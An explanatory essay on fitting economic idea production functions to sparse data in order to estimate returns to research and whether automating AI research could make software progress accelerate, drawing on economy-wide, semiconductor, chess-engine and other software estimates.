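# Fitting models of research automation and AI research speed-up to sparse data

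## The model and its few data points

Economists describe technological progress with an idea production function, an equation that relates a technology's rate of improvement to the research going into it and the level it has already reached. Charles Jones introduced the standard version in 1995 to explain growth in national productivity, and economists have since applied it to computer chips, crops and medicine. AI companies use their models to write code, analyse papers and generate training data, so better AI adds to the research that produces better AI. AI forecasters use the function to estimate whether this loop makes progress speed up and, if so, how sharply.

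In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if research stalls because it needs something AI cannot supply. The outcome depends on a handful of parameters, and data are scarce even for fitting the three in the simplest model. Published fits draw on one country's productivity statistics, the version history of one chess program, staff and computing figures from four AI companies, and results for a dozen or so frontier models.

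### The equation

Jones's function has the form

dA/dt = θ · I^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In work on AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power that a model needs to reach a given level of capability. If a result that once took 100 chips now takes 10, A has risen tenfold. I is research input, a single measure that combines researchers, computing power and other resources. θ only sets the units.

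The two exponents carry the economics. The parallelization exponent λ is the percentage rise in the rate of discovery when research input at one moment rises by 1%. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". Diminishing returns, β, describe how quickly further improvement gets harder as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

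g_A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

Each doubling of the technology level A divides its growth rate by 2^β unless research input rises to compensate. If λ and β are both 1, research input must double each time A doubles to keep the growth rate constant. If β is zero, a constant research staff sustains a constant growth rate, as in Paul Romer's 1990 model. If β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier.

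*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes economic growth as research productivity times the number of researchers, with productivity falling and the number of researchers rising. This is the λ = 1 case of the model, and the fall in productivity corresponds to a positive β.

### Returns to research as a ratio of growth rates

Suppose research input and technology each grow at a constant rate, a path that economists call balanced growth. Taking logarithms of the growth equation and differentiating with respect to time gives

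rate of change of log g_A = λ · g_I − β · g_A

where g_I is the growth rate of research input. On a balanced path g_A is constant, so the left side is zero and the two terms on the right cancel. Hence

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

Returns to research, denoted r, are the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1% more research input. If research input grows by 20% a year and technology by 30%, r is 1.5, and doubling research input eventually yields one and a half doublings of technology, or a factor of about 2.8.

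In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to fit the function, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this division the naive method and recommend it for back-of-the-envelope work. The method is appealing because it needs only two average growth rates. They show that it also tolerates some departure from balanced growth, since the ratio stays close to the true r when research input rises steadily and λ is fairly large. When λ is small, the ratio can be inaccurate, because for a given r a small λ implies a small β, and technology then takes a long time to adjust to any change in the growth of research.

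### When the technology does its own research

Now let AI do all of the research, with the stock of computer chips fixed. Assume also that AI labour rises one for one with software, so that software twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research input is then proportional to A, and the growth equation becomes

g_A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ exceeds β, so that r exceeds 1, the growth rate rises as the technology improves. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it continues even when human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. At r = 1 the exponent is zero and growth stays exponential. Below 1, growth slows and each doubling takes longer than the last.

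Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy version that needs no calculus. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the waits are 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the waits shrink by a quarter each time, from 2 months to 1.5 and then to about 1.1. These waits sum to eight months, when software efficiency in the toy model becomes infinite. In the notation above, with λ = 1, the slowing case has a β of about 1.58 and an r of 0.63, and the accelerating case has a β of about 0.58 and an r of 1.7.

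Although the equation goes to infinity, economists who speak of explosive growth mean only that it holds over some limited range. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that the exponents may change along the way.

The one-for-one assumption deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. The number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run depends on how much computing power each copy needs to run, but most measured series track the computing power needed to train a model. Eth and Davidson concede that a training series therefore does not translate directly into the threshold, although they argue that developers can use training efficiency gains to build larger and more capable models, which would strengthen the loop.

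The threshold at r = 1 also comes from a single-sector model, in which one technology improves itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a condition on the combined strength of the feedback loops that connect several research sectors and the wider economy.

### What the ratio leaves open

A forecaster who knows only r can tell which side of the threshold a technology is on, but not how fast it will move from there. The following example applies two parameter pairs, both with an r of 1.5, to the history used above, in which research input grew by 20% a year and technology by 30%.

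| | λ = 1, β = 0.67 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly push on the growth rate from rising research input (λ · g_I) | +20% | +6% |
| Yearly drag from diminishing returns (β · g_A) | −20% | −6% |
| Effect of one doubling of technology on the growth rate, research fully automated | × 1.26 | × 1.07 |
| Time until the equation reaches infinity, if the first doubling takes a year | about 5 years | about 15 years |
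| Initial effect of a tenfold jump in research input | × 10 | × 2 |

Push and drag cancel in both columns, so both pairs produce the same steady 30% a year and fit the history equally well. The history doesn't show how large the cancelling terms were. Econometricians call this an identification problem. The data can determine r, but many combinations of λ and β fit equally well.

The bottom row matters most when AI labour first becomes plentiful. If a laboratory's research input jumps tenfold, its progress at first speeds up by a factor of 10^λ, which is tenfold for one pair and twofold for the other. If research input then keeps growing as before, technology eventually ends up about 32 times higher (10^1.5) than it would otherwise have been for both pairs, which differ only in how long it takes to reach that level.

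A low λ makes both slowdown and acceleration more gradual. In Eth and Davidson's example with an r of 0.7, the first doubling takes one month. They leave out stepping on toes, which amounts to setting λ at 1, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before and software improves roughly 30-fold in 300 days. With the same r and a λ of 0.3, each doubling takes only 9% longer, and the gain over 300 days is about 160-fold. This comparison overstates the gain at the low λ, because a first doubling as short as one month is harder to reach when extra researchers add so little. But it does show that an r below 1 is weak reassurance without a value for λ.

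### Bottlenecks

So far research input has been a single quantity. In practice AI research uses labour, human or artificial, and computing power for experiments, and no one expects a million AI researchers sharing one chip to get far. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists usually build it in through the constant-elasticity (CES) formula:

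I = [a · L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here L is labour, E is computing power for experiments, and a is the weight on labour. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck on output.

With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula reduces to I = 1/(0.5/L + 0.5/E). One unit each of labour (L) and computing power (E) gives a research input (I) of 1. Ten times the labour with the same computing power raises it to 1.82, and no amount of labour raises it above 2.

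The height of the ceiling depends heavily on σ. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research capital in the United States at 0.7 to 0.8, using patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to measure output. With equal weights, the ceiling is 5 times the starting input at σ = 0.7 and 16 times at σ = 0.8. Their estimate covers research across the whole American economy, and computing power in an AI laboratory may be easier or harder to replace than laboratory equipment in general.

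A bottleneck also changes the test for acceleration. Research input no longer rises one for one with AI labour, so r must be multiplied by the elasticity of research input to labour, the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. Progress accelerates only if the product exceeds 1. In the example with σ = 0.5, the elasticity starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.09 once labour has grown tenfold. With an r of 1.5, it would have to exceed 0.67, so progress in this example slows from the start even though r is well above 1.

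### Automation share and research speed-up

Forecasters often conflate two measures of how far AI has taken over research. The automation share, f, is the fraction of tasks that AI does in place of people. The research speed-up is the rate of progress with AI help divided by the rate without it.

In a project of ten equally long tasks done one after another, the automation share is 0.9 if AI takes over nine of them. If AI finishes its tasks instantly, the project takes a tenth of the time. If AI works three times as fast as people, the project takes 40% of the time, a speed-up of 2.5. If AI only matches human speed, the share is still 0.9 and the project finishes no sooner, although it may cost less. If a forecaster enters the tenfold gain as a tenfold rise in research input, the model still raises that input to the power λ, so at λ = 0.3 the rate of discovery only doubles.

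Eth and Davidson note, however, that people freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones, which raises the speed-up above what a fixed division of labour would allow. Cunningham and colleagues caution that companies may keep employing people for tasks AI can do at the same cost, because adoption is slow or regulation requires human workers. They also caution that a gain in output per employee overstates the gain in research, since labour is only one of the inputs.

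### Where the numbers come from

Modellers estimate a parameter by fitting the equation to observed series and reporting the value that fits best, with a margin of error. They calibrate it by borrowing a value from another study, often of a different technology. When they can do neither, they choose a value by judgement. A single model commonly mixes all three methods, and a reader who sees only the final forecast cannot tell which method produced which value.

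Eth and Davidson calibrate by taking r for AI software from fields such as image recognition and computer chess, where researchers at Epoch AI, a group that collects data on AI development, had measured both progress and research effort. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) also calibrates, drawing on a review of earlier econometric studies. The values in that review vary widely, and borrowing one of them hides the uncertainty without reducing it. For one of the function's parameters, a single specification in a study of rich countries by Michael Porter and Scott Stern gave results from 0.02 to 0.90.

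Inputs based on judgement draw the sharpest complaints. After Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden published their simulation *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* in 2025, a commenter on LessWrong objected that half of the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The commenter feared that readers would mistake formal presentation for evidence. That seems a fair warning about reading such models, though readers can at least challenge a guess that is written down as a parameter.

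Bayesian methods combine estimation with judgement. Before seeing the data, the modeller sets a prior, which is a range of plausible values, and then uses the data to update it. Erdil and colleagues note that this works even with fewer observations than parameters. With so little data, though, the result stays close to the prior, so they advise wide priors and warn against including beliefs that came from the data, which would count the same evidence twice.

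### Why the data are few

Companies keep their research inputs private. Cunningham and colleagues list the data a fit would need, and for the computing power that laboratories use to run AI models for research, they write "No data available." Outsiders can estimate total staff at the leading companies, but not how many are researchers. Estimates of research spending exist for several companies, but not as a series over time.

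Gaps like these can move r across the threshold. In the earlier example, research staff grew at 20% a year and technology at 30%, which gives an r of 1.5. But if the laboratory spends as much on computing power for experiments as on staff, and that computing power grows at 60% a year, the result changes. Weighting each input by its share of spending, as Cunningham and colleagues do, gives research input growth of 40% and an r of 0.75, so the same history implies that the speed-up fades.

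Frontier language models also have only a few years of history, and estimates of the computing power behind models released since 2024 are uncertain. Erdil and colleagues observe that in a new field, a narrow count of researchers can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base, and the choice between the two directly affects the estimate of r. Software efficiency cannot be measured directly, so researchers either track the computing power needed to pass one fixed benchmark or infer an average efficiency from a statistical model. Estimates of national productivity can also differ widely, even though economists have measured it for decades. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate for China of 3.6% growth a year from 1978 to 2004 and another of about zero, a difference that comes largely from the output figures used.

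More years of data help less than one would expect. In principle, fitting three parameters takes three periods of growth, and so four readings of A. The simplest allowance for random noise requires one more reading. But research input and technology must also move independently over those readings, and both usually just rise. If the logarithms of the two series have a correlation of ρ, the number of observations useful for separating λ from β is multiplied by 1 − ρ². Erdil and colleagues put the correlation at 0.974 for American productivity and research input from 1948 to 2014, which leaves about 3 useful observations out of 67.

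Sixty-seven years of steady growth can still determine r reasonably well, provided that research input drives the technology at all. But Erdil and colleagues find that in many fields the data don't establish this, because no available measure of research input explains the path of progress significantly better than setting λ to zero. Nearly everyone believes that more research produced the progress in those fields, but their reasons have to come from outside the series.

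## Economy-wide productivity and computer chips

Modellers who need an existing value for r often use the work of Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort and its results for the whole American economy and for fields as narrow as cotton growing. Their study circulated as a working paper in 2017 and appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. Its figures give an r of about 0.32 for economy-wide productivity and about 5 for computer chips. One value is below the threshold of 1 and the other is above it, so a forecaster's conclusion depends on which one they use.

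### Counting researchers by their pay

Research statistics usually record spending, only part of which goes to salaries. Bloom and colleagues divide total spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, and use the result, the number of graduates the budget could have hired, as research input. If a budget grows by 7% a year and graduate pay by 3%, research input grows by about 4%.

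Adjusting research spending with an ordinary price index would be misleading. Suppose a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing at a steady rate forever. Their pay would rise with the technology, so the research budget would grow faster than prices. Progress per inflation-adjusted dollar would then fall, even though each researcher achieved as much as before.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, partly because economists don't agree on any other value. Research productivity, the growth rate divided by research input, then falls by β percent whenever the technology improves by 1%. Hence

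β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

and r is 1/β. Unlike the simple ratio of growth rates, this calculation doesn't require balanced growth.

### Economy-wide productivity

For the whole economy, the measure of technology is total factor productivity, the output that businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. Bloom and colleagues average its growth by decade from the 1930s to the 2000s, which gives eight data points. For research spending, they use the national accounts' figure for investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films.

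Between the 1930s and the years 2000–2014, research input rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth fell by a little under half over the same time. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. The online appendix by Bloom and colleagues (2019) implies that productivity itself grew by about 1.65% a year, so

β = 5.1 / 1.65 ≈ 3.1 and r = 1 / 3.1 ≈ 0.32

By this estimate, doubling research input eventually raises productivity by about a quarter. In the 2017 version, productivity growth was nearer 1.5% and β was 3.4, which gives an r of 0.29. The simple ratio of growth rates, 1.65 / 4.3, gives a higher r of 0.38 because it ignores the slowdown in productivity growth.

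The choice of pay series matters more. As more people attend university, the average graduate may become less able, and pay for a graduate of constant ability would rise faster than the series shows. When Bloom and colleagues add one percentage point a year to pay growth, β drops to 2.5 and r rises to 0.4. Dividing by GDP per person instead of graduate pay gives a β of 2.6.

Another worry is that countries use ideas from abroad, which a count of domestic researchers may miss. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) remarks that nobody believes Luxembourg grows only through its own researchers' ideas. But counting researchers in more countries changes little. The number of researchers in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose 3.4-fold between 1981 and 2015, or about 3.6% a year.

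The economy-wide r would be 1 only if research input had grown by about 0.85% a year since the 1930s. At that rate, research input would have less than doubled, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured a 23-fold rise. Errors in the data could plausibly move r from 0.3 to 0.4, but they could hardly move it to 1.

### Computer chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which corresponds to continuous growth of 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. For research input they add up the budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers, using patent records to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Research input rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year:

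β = 6.8 / 35 ≈ 0.2 and r ≈ 5

Even diminishing returns this mild have a large effect over decades. If research input had stayed at its 1971 level, the equation implies that transistor counts would have risen about a thousandfold by 2014, compared with about three-millionfold under Moore's law.

The estimate depends on whose research is counted. If every company's budget is weighted by its share of semiconductor patents, research productivity falls by 4.8% a year and r is 7.3. With a broader count, it falls by 7.6% a year and r is 4.6. Intel's budget alone would give an r of 2.6, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its later growth is weak evidence about the industry's growth. Bloom and colleagues also try a λ of 0.75. This reduces the fall in research productivity to 5.1% a year and β to 0.15, but r stays at about 5, so these data don't determine λ.

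Chips have never improved explosively, despite an r of 5, because people design them. Better chips help chip research only indirectly, for instance by running better design software. Capturing that effect requires a model of linked sectors, such as the one by Davidson and colleagues.

### Why the two values differ fifteenfold

Research productivity fell at similar rates in the two cases, by 5.1% a year for the economy and 6.8% for chips. But measured technology grew by 1.65% a year for the economy and 35% for chips, about 21 times as fast. This difference in growth accounts for almost all of the gap in r, and r varies across the other fields in the study for the same reason. The table's growth rates for corn and company sales are implied by the published β values.

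| Field and period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Yearly growth of technology | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 1.65% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 35% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn yield, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 1.4% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn yield, crop protection included, 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 1.4% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Sales of listed companies, three decades | 11.1% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

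Bloom and colleagues take the low β for chips to mean that chips have the weakest diminishing returns of the technologies they compare. In their view, research productivity fell quickly only because demand for better chips drew in so much research.

But β also depends on the unit. If we measure chips by the square root of their transistor count, growth halves to 17.5% a year, β doubles to 0.4 and r halves to 2.5, even though the chips' history is the same. The choice of unit matters because a chip's usefulness need not rise in proportion to its transistor count. In their appendix, Bloom and colleagues use the chip industry's total factor productivity as the technology and get a β of 0.3, which gives an r of about 3.

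The threshold of 1 applies only when technology is measured in a unit where a 1% improvement supplies 1% more research. Software efficiency might meet that condition, but there is no such conversion from transistor counts or national productivity to research. Both 0.32 and 5 are therefore poor values to borrow for AI software, however well they describe the past.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

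In this literature, ideas are getting "harder to find" if a fixed number of researchers produces ever smaller percentage gains. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate question would be whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

Economists had long been able to explain the national figures without assuming that ideas were getting harder to find. If the number of products grows as fast as the number of researchers, each product has as many researchers as before and can keep improving at a constant rate. Bloom and colleagues tested this by studying individual products, and found that research productivity was falling for nearly all of them. They also followed 469 listed companies over three decades and found that only about 12% had rising research productivity. Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that other studies have reached similar results.

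Research productivity has not fallen in every case. It rose slightly for cotton when crop protection counts as research. In cancer research, the years of life saved per publication increased until the mid-1980s and then declined, so ideas in a young field may become easier to find before they become harder. Bui (2025), in slides also titled *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, points out that the case studies cover established technologies and may miss emerging ones, which matters for AI because it is a much younger field than corn breeding.

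Critics have also questioned the output measures. Bui summarises the published article's reply. Research input doubles every 10 to 15 years, so a better measure of output would show constant research productivity only if growth rates on that measure doubled just as often. No one has observed such growth, and if current measures steadily understate progress, research productivity would still trend downward.

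A more serious challenge comes from Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), who argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that ideas are not getting harder to find. They linked the US Census Bureau's research surveys to its records of manufacturing plants from 1976 to 2018, which gave them more than 670,000 observations. They used these to estimate how much more productive a plant is when its parent company spent 1% more on research the year before.

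That elasticity rose from 0.010 in 1977–1991 to 0.019 in 2008–2018. To check that the link wasn't just higher productivity leading to more spending, Ando and colleagues repeated the estimate using only the research spending predicted by tax credits, and found the same rise. The elasticity also rises when they compare each plant with itself over time, though the values are lower. The return on an extra dollar of research rose from 8.8% to 23.5%, assuming that knowledge loses 15% of its value each year.

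They also ask why companies kept raising their research budgets if research productivity was falling by 8% to 10% a year. For chips, Bloom and colleagues answer that demand grew fast enough to make the spending worthwhile despite the decline. It is less clear that this explains the behaviour of companies in general.

The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. With an elasticity of 0.019, a company that doubles its research gets a one-time productivity gain of about 1.3%. To keep productivity rising, it must keep expanding its research, which is what Bloom and colleagues mean by ideas getting harder to find. Bui reports a separate calculation from Census manufacturing data, in which research productivity fell by 7.8% a year, or by 6.0% when research was measured by the number of scientists instead of spending.

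Ando and colleagues challenge the assumption that returns to research stay constant. Their elasticity, which is similar to r but measured at the company level, nearly doubled in four decades. But it leaves out how one company's research benefits others, which is a large part of r for the whole economy. It is also based on company revenue, so it partly reflects sales won from rivals.

After ruling out interest rates, research costs and several other causes, Ando and colleagues conclude that new products now make competitors' products obsolete faster. This could explain why research pays better for the company that does it. It doesn't by itself explain why national productivity growth didn't rise, because the economy keeps the better product when the old one disappears.

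The cause of the decline remains open, even if the decline is well established. Bloom and colleagues mention two possible causes besides ideas getting harder to find. Companies may do more research just to defend their market position, and governments may fund too little basic science. The online essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It’s Not Ideas* also argues that a gap between research inputs and results does not prove that ideas have become harder to find.

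### Falling talent in a growing profession

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, attribute a substantial part of the decline in research productivity to a large fall in researchers' average ability, which they estimate from data on earnings inside and outside research. People choose research partly because they are good at it, so average ability falls as the profession takes in a larger share of the workforce.

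A simplified example shows why the effect is temporary. Suppose research ability is very unequal and the most able people become researchers first, so that researchers' combined ability grows with the square root of their share of the workforce. If the profession expands from 1% to 4% of a fixed workforce, the number of researchers quadruples but their combined ability only doubles. If the workforce quadruples and the share stays at 1%, combined ability quadruples too. Research can't absorb an ever larger share of workers, so this drag must eventually end. Jones attributes over 80% of American growth since 1950 to rising research intensity, better education and better use of talent, and notes that none of these can continue indefinitely.

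Bloom and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. Less able researchers earn less, so they add less to spending and therefore to measured research input. But this correction works only if the pay series tracks the pay of a person of constant ability, and Bloom and colleagues admit that theirs may not.

If falling ability reduced the true growth of research input by one percentage point a year, β would drop to 2.5 and r would rise to 0.4, as in their adjusted pay series. For r to reach the threshold of 1, average ability would need to have fallen about twelvefold since the 1930s. Ekerdt and Wu's argument is a good reason to raise the economy-wide r, but it probably can't raise r above 1 on its own.

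### From human researchers to AI

All these estimates describe human researchers, whose numbers grew by a few percent a year. The data do not show that λ and β would be the same for AI, and there are reasons to expect either higher or lower values.

A company that wants more human researchers must eventually hire less able ones, but it can run extra copies of its best AI model. Any part of the measured decline that comes from falling ability should therefore disappear with AI researchers, and r would be higher than estimates based on human data. The larger the effect that Ekerdt and Wu found, the more a forecaster should raise the estimate of r.

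The effect of AI on duplication is harder to predict. Copies of one model have the same training and may pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ, but they can also share results immediately, which would raise it. Bloom and colleagues argue that duplication is worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually. AI labour could grow tenfold in months, so even a λ that fits decades of human research well may be too high for a sudden expansion.

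The part of β that comes from the technology should carry over to research done by AI, because if researchers found the easy improvements first, AI will face the hard ones too. The part that comes from human learning may not carry over. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Benjamin Jones showing that inventors now file their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams than they used to, apparently because they have more to learn before they can contribute. An AI model learns the existing literature once, in training, and every copy then has it, which would lower β.

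AI systems that do research could also keep improving to an extent that people can't. Charles Jones argues that the quality of human researchers cannot replace growth in their number. If each year of schooling raises a researcher's output by 5%, then 20 years raises output by a fixed factor, and the next generation starts again from zero. Each new AI model, however, can start from a higher level than the last. Suppose a 1% better technology allows 1% more copies and makes each copy 0.5% more productive. Research input then rises by 1.5%, and self-sustaining acceleration needs an r of only 0.67, though the economy-wide value would still be below that.

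Research budgets paid for laboratories and materials as well as salaries, so r in these estimates is the return to expanding the whole budget. AI that replaces only researchers expands only part of the research input, so the correction for bottlenecks applies and lowers the effective r. If researchers account for half of research input, an r of 0.32 is effectively 0.16 at first.

A laboratory could estimate λ experimentally by giving the same research problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of a model, with equal computing power for each copy, and comparing the rates of progress. Repeating the test with a mixture of different models would show how much of the duplicated work comes from shared training.

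To estimate β for AI, a laboratory could ask the same model to improve a technology from several points in its history, such as the best software of 2005, 2010 and 2015. The model must not have seen the later solutions, which is difficult to guarantee. If the effort needed for each further gain rose as fast for the model as it had for people, the difficulty would lie in the technology, and the human β would also apply to AI. If the effort rose more slowly, the human β would be too high for AI.

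If Ekerdt and Wu's explanation is right, research productivity should fall more slowly where research has stopped growing as a share of the workforce than where the share is still rising. This can be tested without any AI.

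## Chess engines and other measured software

Software development resembles AI research more closely than corn breeding does, and some software projects have good records of both effort and results. The values of r that Eth and Davidson borrowed come largely from Erdil and colleagues, who fitted the idea production function to a chess engine and four other kinds of software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls their work the most detailed study so far of returns to software research. Erdil and colleagues estimated r at 0.825 for chess, their best-measured software case, with a margin of error that includes 1.

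### Four ways to fit the equation

The growth equation has an exact solution. Between two dates t₁ and t₂,

A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β · θ · ∫ I(t)^λ dt

The left side measures progress after correcting for rising difficulty. The right side adds up research input over the period, after correcting for duplicated work. Real data always deviate from this smooth path, and the four methods Erdil and colleagues compare differ mainly in how they treat the deviations.

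**The naive growth ratio** needs only two average growth rates and ignores the deviations altogether, so it gives no margin of error.

**Linear regression** takes the logarithm of the growth equation, which turns it into a straight-line relationship:

log(growth rate) = log θ − β · log A + λ · log I + error

Standard software can then estimate λ and β. The readings must be close enough together that research input barely changes between them. Technology must also rise in every interval, because a negative growth rate has no logarithm. American productivity fell between 1976 and 1983, so the method doesn't work on the yearly series. Longer intervals would remove the negative growth rates, but research input would change too much within each one.

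**Maximum likelihood** uses an explicit model of chance and picks the combination of parameters that makes the observed series most probable. In the version that Erdil and colleagues use, technology drifts upward with random fluctuations around the trend, so it can fall for a while. More research has the same effect as more time, so if it doubles the expected progress in a month, the typical fluctuation grows by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of 2.

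The method uses the data most efficiently when the model of randomness is right, but theory gives little guidance in choosing one. In one version, random variation is independent for each unit of research, while in another it is shared by all research done at the same moment. Erdil and colleagues found that this seemingly small difference substantially changes λ, β and r. The fit also needs far more measurements than the minimum, because a handful is too few to judge its quality.

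Bayesian inference adds a prior to the same kind of random model and gives a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. With plenty of data, it agrees with maximum likelihood, but it can also work with a single observation of growth.

For American productivity from 1948 to 2014, the naive ratio gives an r of 0.27, and maximum likelihood gives nearly the same value, 0.25. Maximum likelihood also gives separate estimates of λ, 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82, and β, 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5. To see how much chance affects the result, Erdil and colleagues used the bootstrap, repeating the fit on 100 simulated or resampled histories. In six of them λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. A test of whether λ could be zero gave a p-value of 0.13, too high to rule out zero at the usual 0.05 threshold. When they excluded the negative cases, and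 so assumed that research helps, the standard error of r was only 0.06.

### The Stockfish estimate

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers improve in public. Its developers regularly rate new versions on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other. A 100-point lead predicts a score of about 64%.

Elo points measure playing strength, but the equation needs software efficiency. The link between them is that a chess engine plays better when it has more computing time. Erdil and colleagues use the Stockfish project's own measurements of this effect to convert a rating gain of ΔE into an efficiency gain:

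efficiency gain = exp(ΔE / 143)

Under this formula, doubling the computing time adds 99 Elo points. A version 99 points stronger on the same hardware therefore counts as twice as efficient, since the old version would need twice the time to play as well. A gain of 200 points counts as a fourfold improvement.

Research input is measured by the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's main testing platform. Volunteers lend it their computers, which play large numbers of games to check whether a proposed change makes the engine stronger. The rating records provide 255 observations of efficiency. The number of tests grew by 23% a year and efficiency by 55%.

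| | Best fit | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Parallelization exponent λ | 0.392 | 0.079 |
| Diminishing returns β | 0.476 | 0.066 |
| Returns to research r | 0.825 | 0.15 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.53 to 1.12. The estimate is clearly above zero, but the data can't show whether r is below 1. Unlike the American productivity series, these data can be used to separate λ from β, because tests and efficiency moved much less closely together.

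With the fitted λ, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%. Each doubling of efficiency slows further progress by about 28% if testing stays constant. If research input rose in proportion to efficiency, as in the fully automated case, each doubling would take 6% longer than the one before. After a thousandfold improvement, the growth rate would still be more than half its starting value.

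The naive ratio for the same data is 0.55 / 0.23, or about 2.4, almost three times the maximum-likelihood estimate. With the fitted parameters, testing that grows by 23% a year can sustain efficiency growth of only 0.825 × 23%, or about 19% a year. Stockfish improved much faster than that. Under the fit, the difference comes from a period in which growth had not yet settled to its long-run rate. The small λ makes this period long, so growth rates averaged over even a decade can give a misleading ratio.

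There is some evidence that testing affected progress. Erdil and colleagues reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.004). They also fitted the model to the first 80% of the observations, once with λ free and once with λ set to zero, and compared the predictions for the remaining 20%. The later observations were about 16 times as probable under the version with λ free. They consider this a slight advantage that different controls or assumptions could overturn.

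Much of the difficulty comes from a jump in efficiency in 2020, when the developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. To allow for it, Erdil and colleagues chose a model of chance that permits rare, large improvements, though jumps of that size were uncommon even in simulations of the fitted model. They also made sure that the first 80% of the data included the jump, because otherwise the comparison would have depended almost entirely on which version happened to allow larger jumps. A count of chess tests also leaves out the wider research on neural networks that made this method possible.

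Volunteers may also lend more computing power when the engine is improving quickly. Testing and progress would then each increase the other, and the fit could overstate or understate the effect of tests. Economists usually handle this with an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research input. Erdil and colleagues found no suitable one for Stockfish. An AI laboratory could create one by randomly assigning computing budgets to research teams, one of the experiments that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill propose in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

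The interval does not include the error from converting Elo ratings. If a doubling of computing time were worth 80 points instead of 99, about a fifth less, the same rating gains would imply 24% faster efficiency growth. The fitted r would rise by the same proportion, to about 1.02, which would move Stockfish across the threshold.

### Four fields with one observation each

For other software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement per field, taken from earlier studies. The fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming. Computer vision programs recognise images. Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error, and its efficiency is measured by how much experience they need. SAT solvers find out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under fixed constraints.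 Erdil and colleagues measured research input in each field by counting the different people who published on the subject.

| Field and period | Time for efficiency to double | Naive r | Bayesian median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
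| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All four medians exceed 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. SAT solvers also have the roughest efficiency figure. Erdil and colleagues derived it from a two-year doubling time for hardware and a study's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

One observation can't determine λ and β separately. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ runs from 0.29 to 6.0 and that for β from 0.22 to 4.1. The interval for r is much narrower because the total growth over the period rules out many combinations of λ and β. Erdil and colleagues gave λ and β broad priors with a median of 1, which imply a prior for r with the same median and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. After a single observation, the interval for r spans a factor of three for computer vision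 and about twelve for linear programming.

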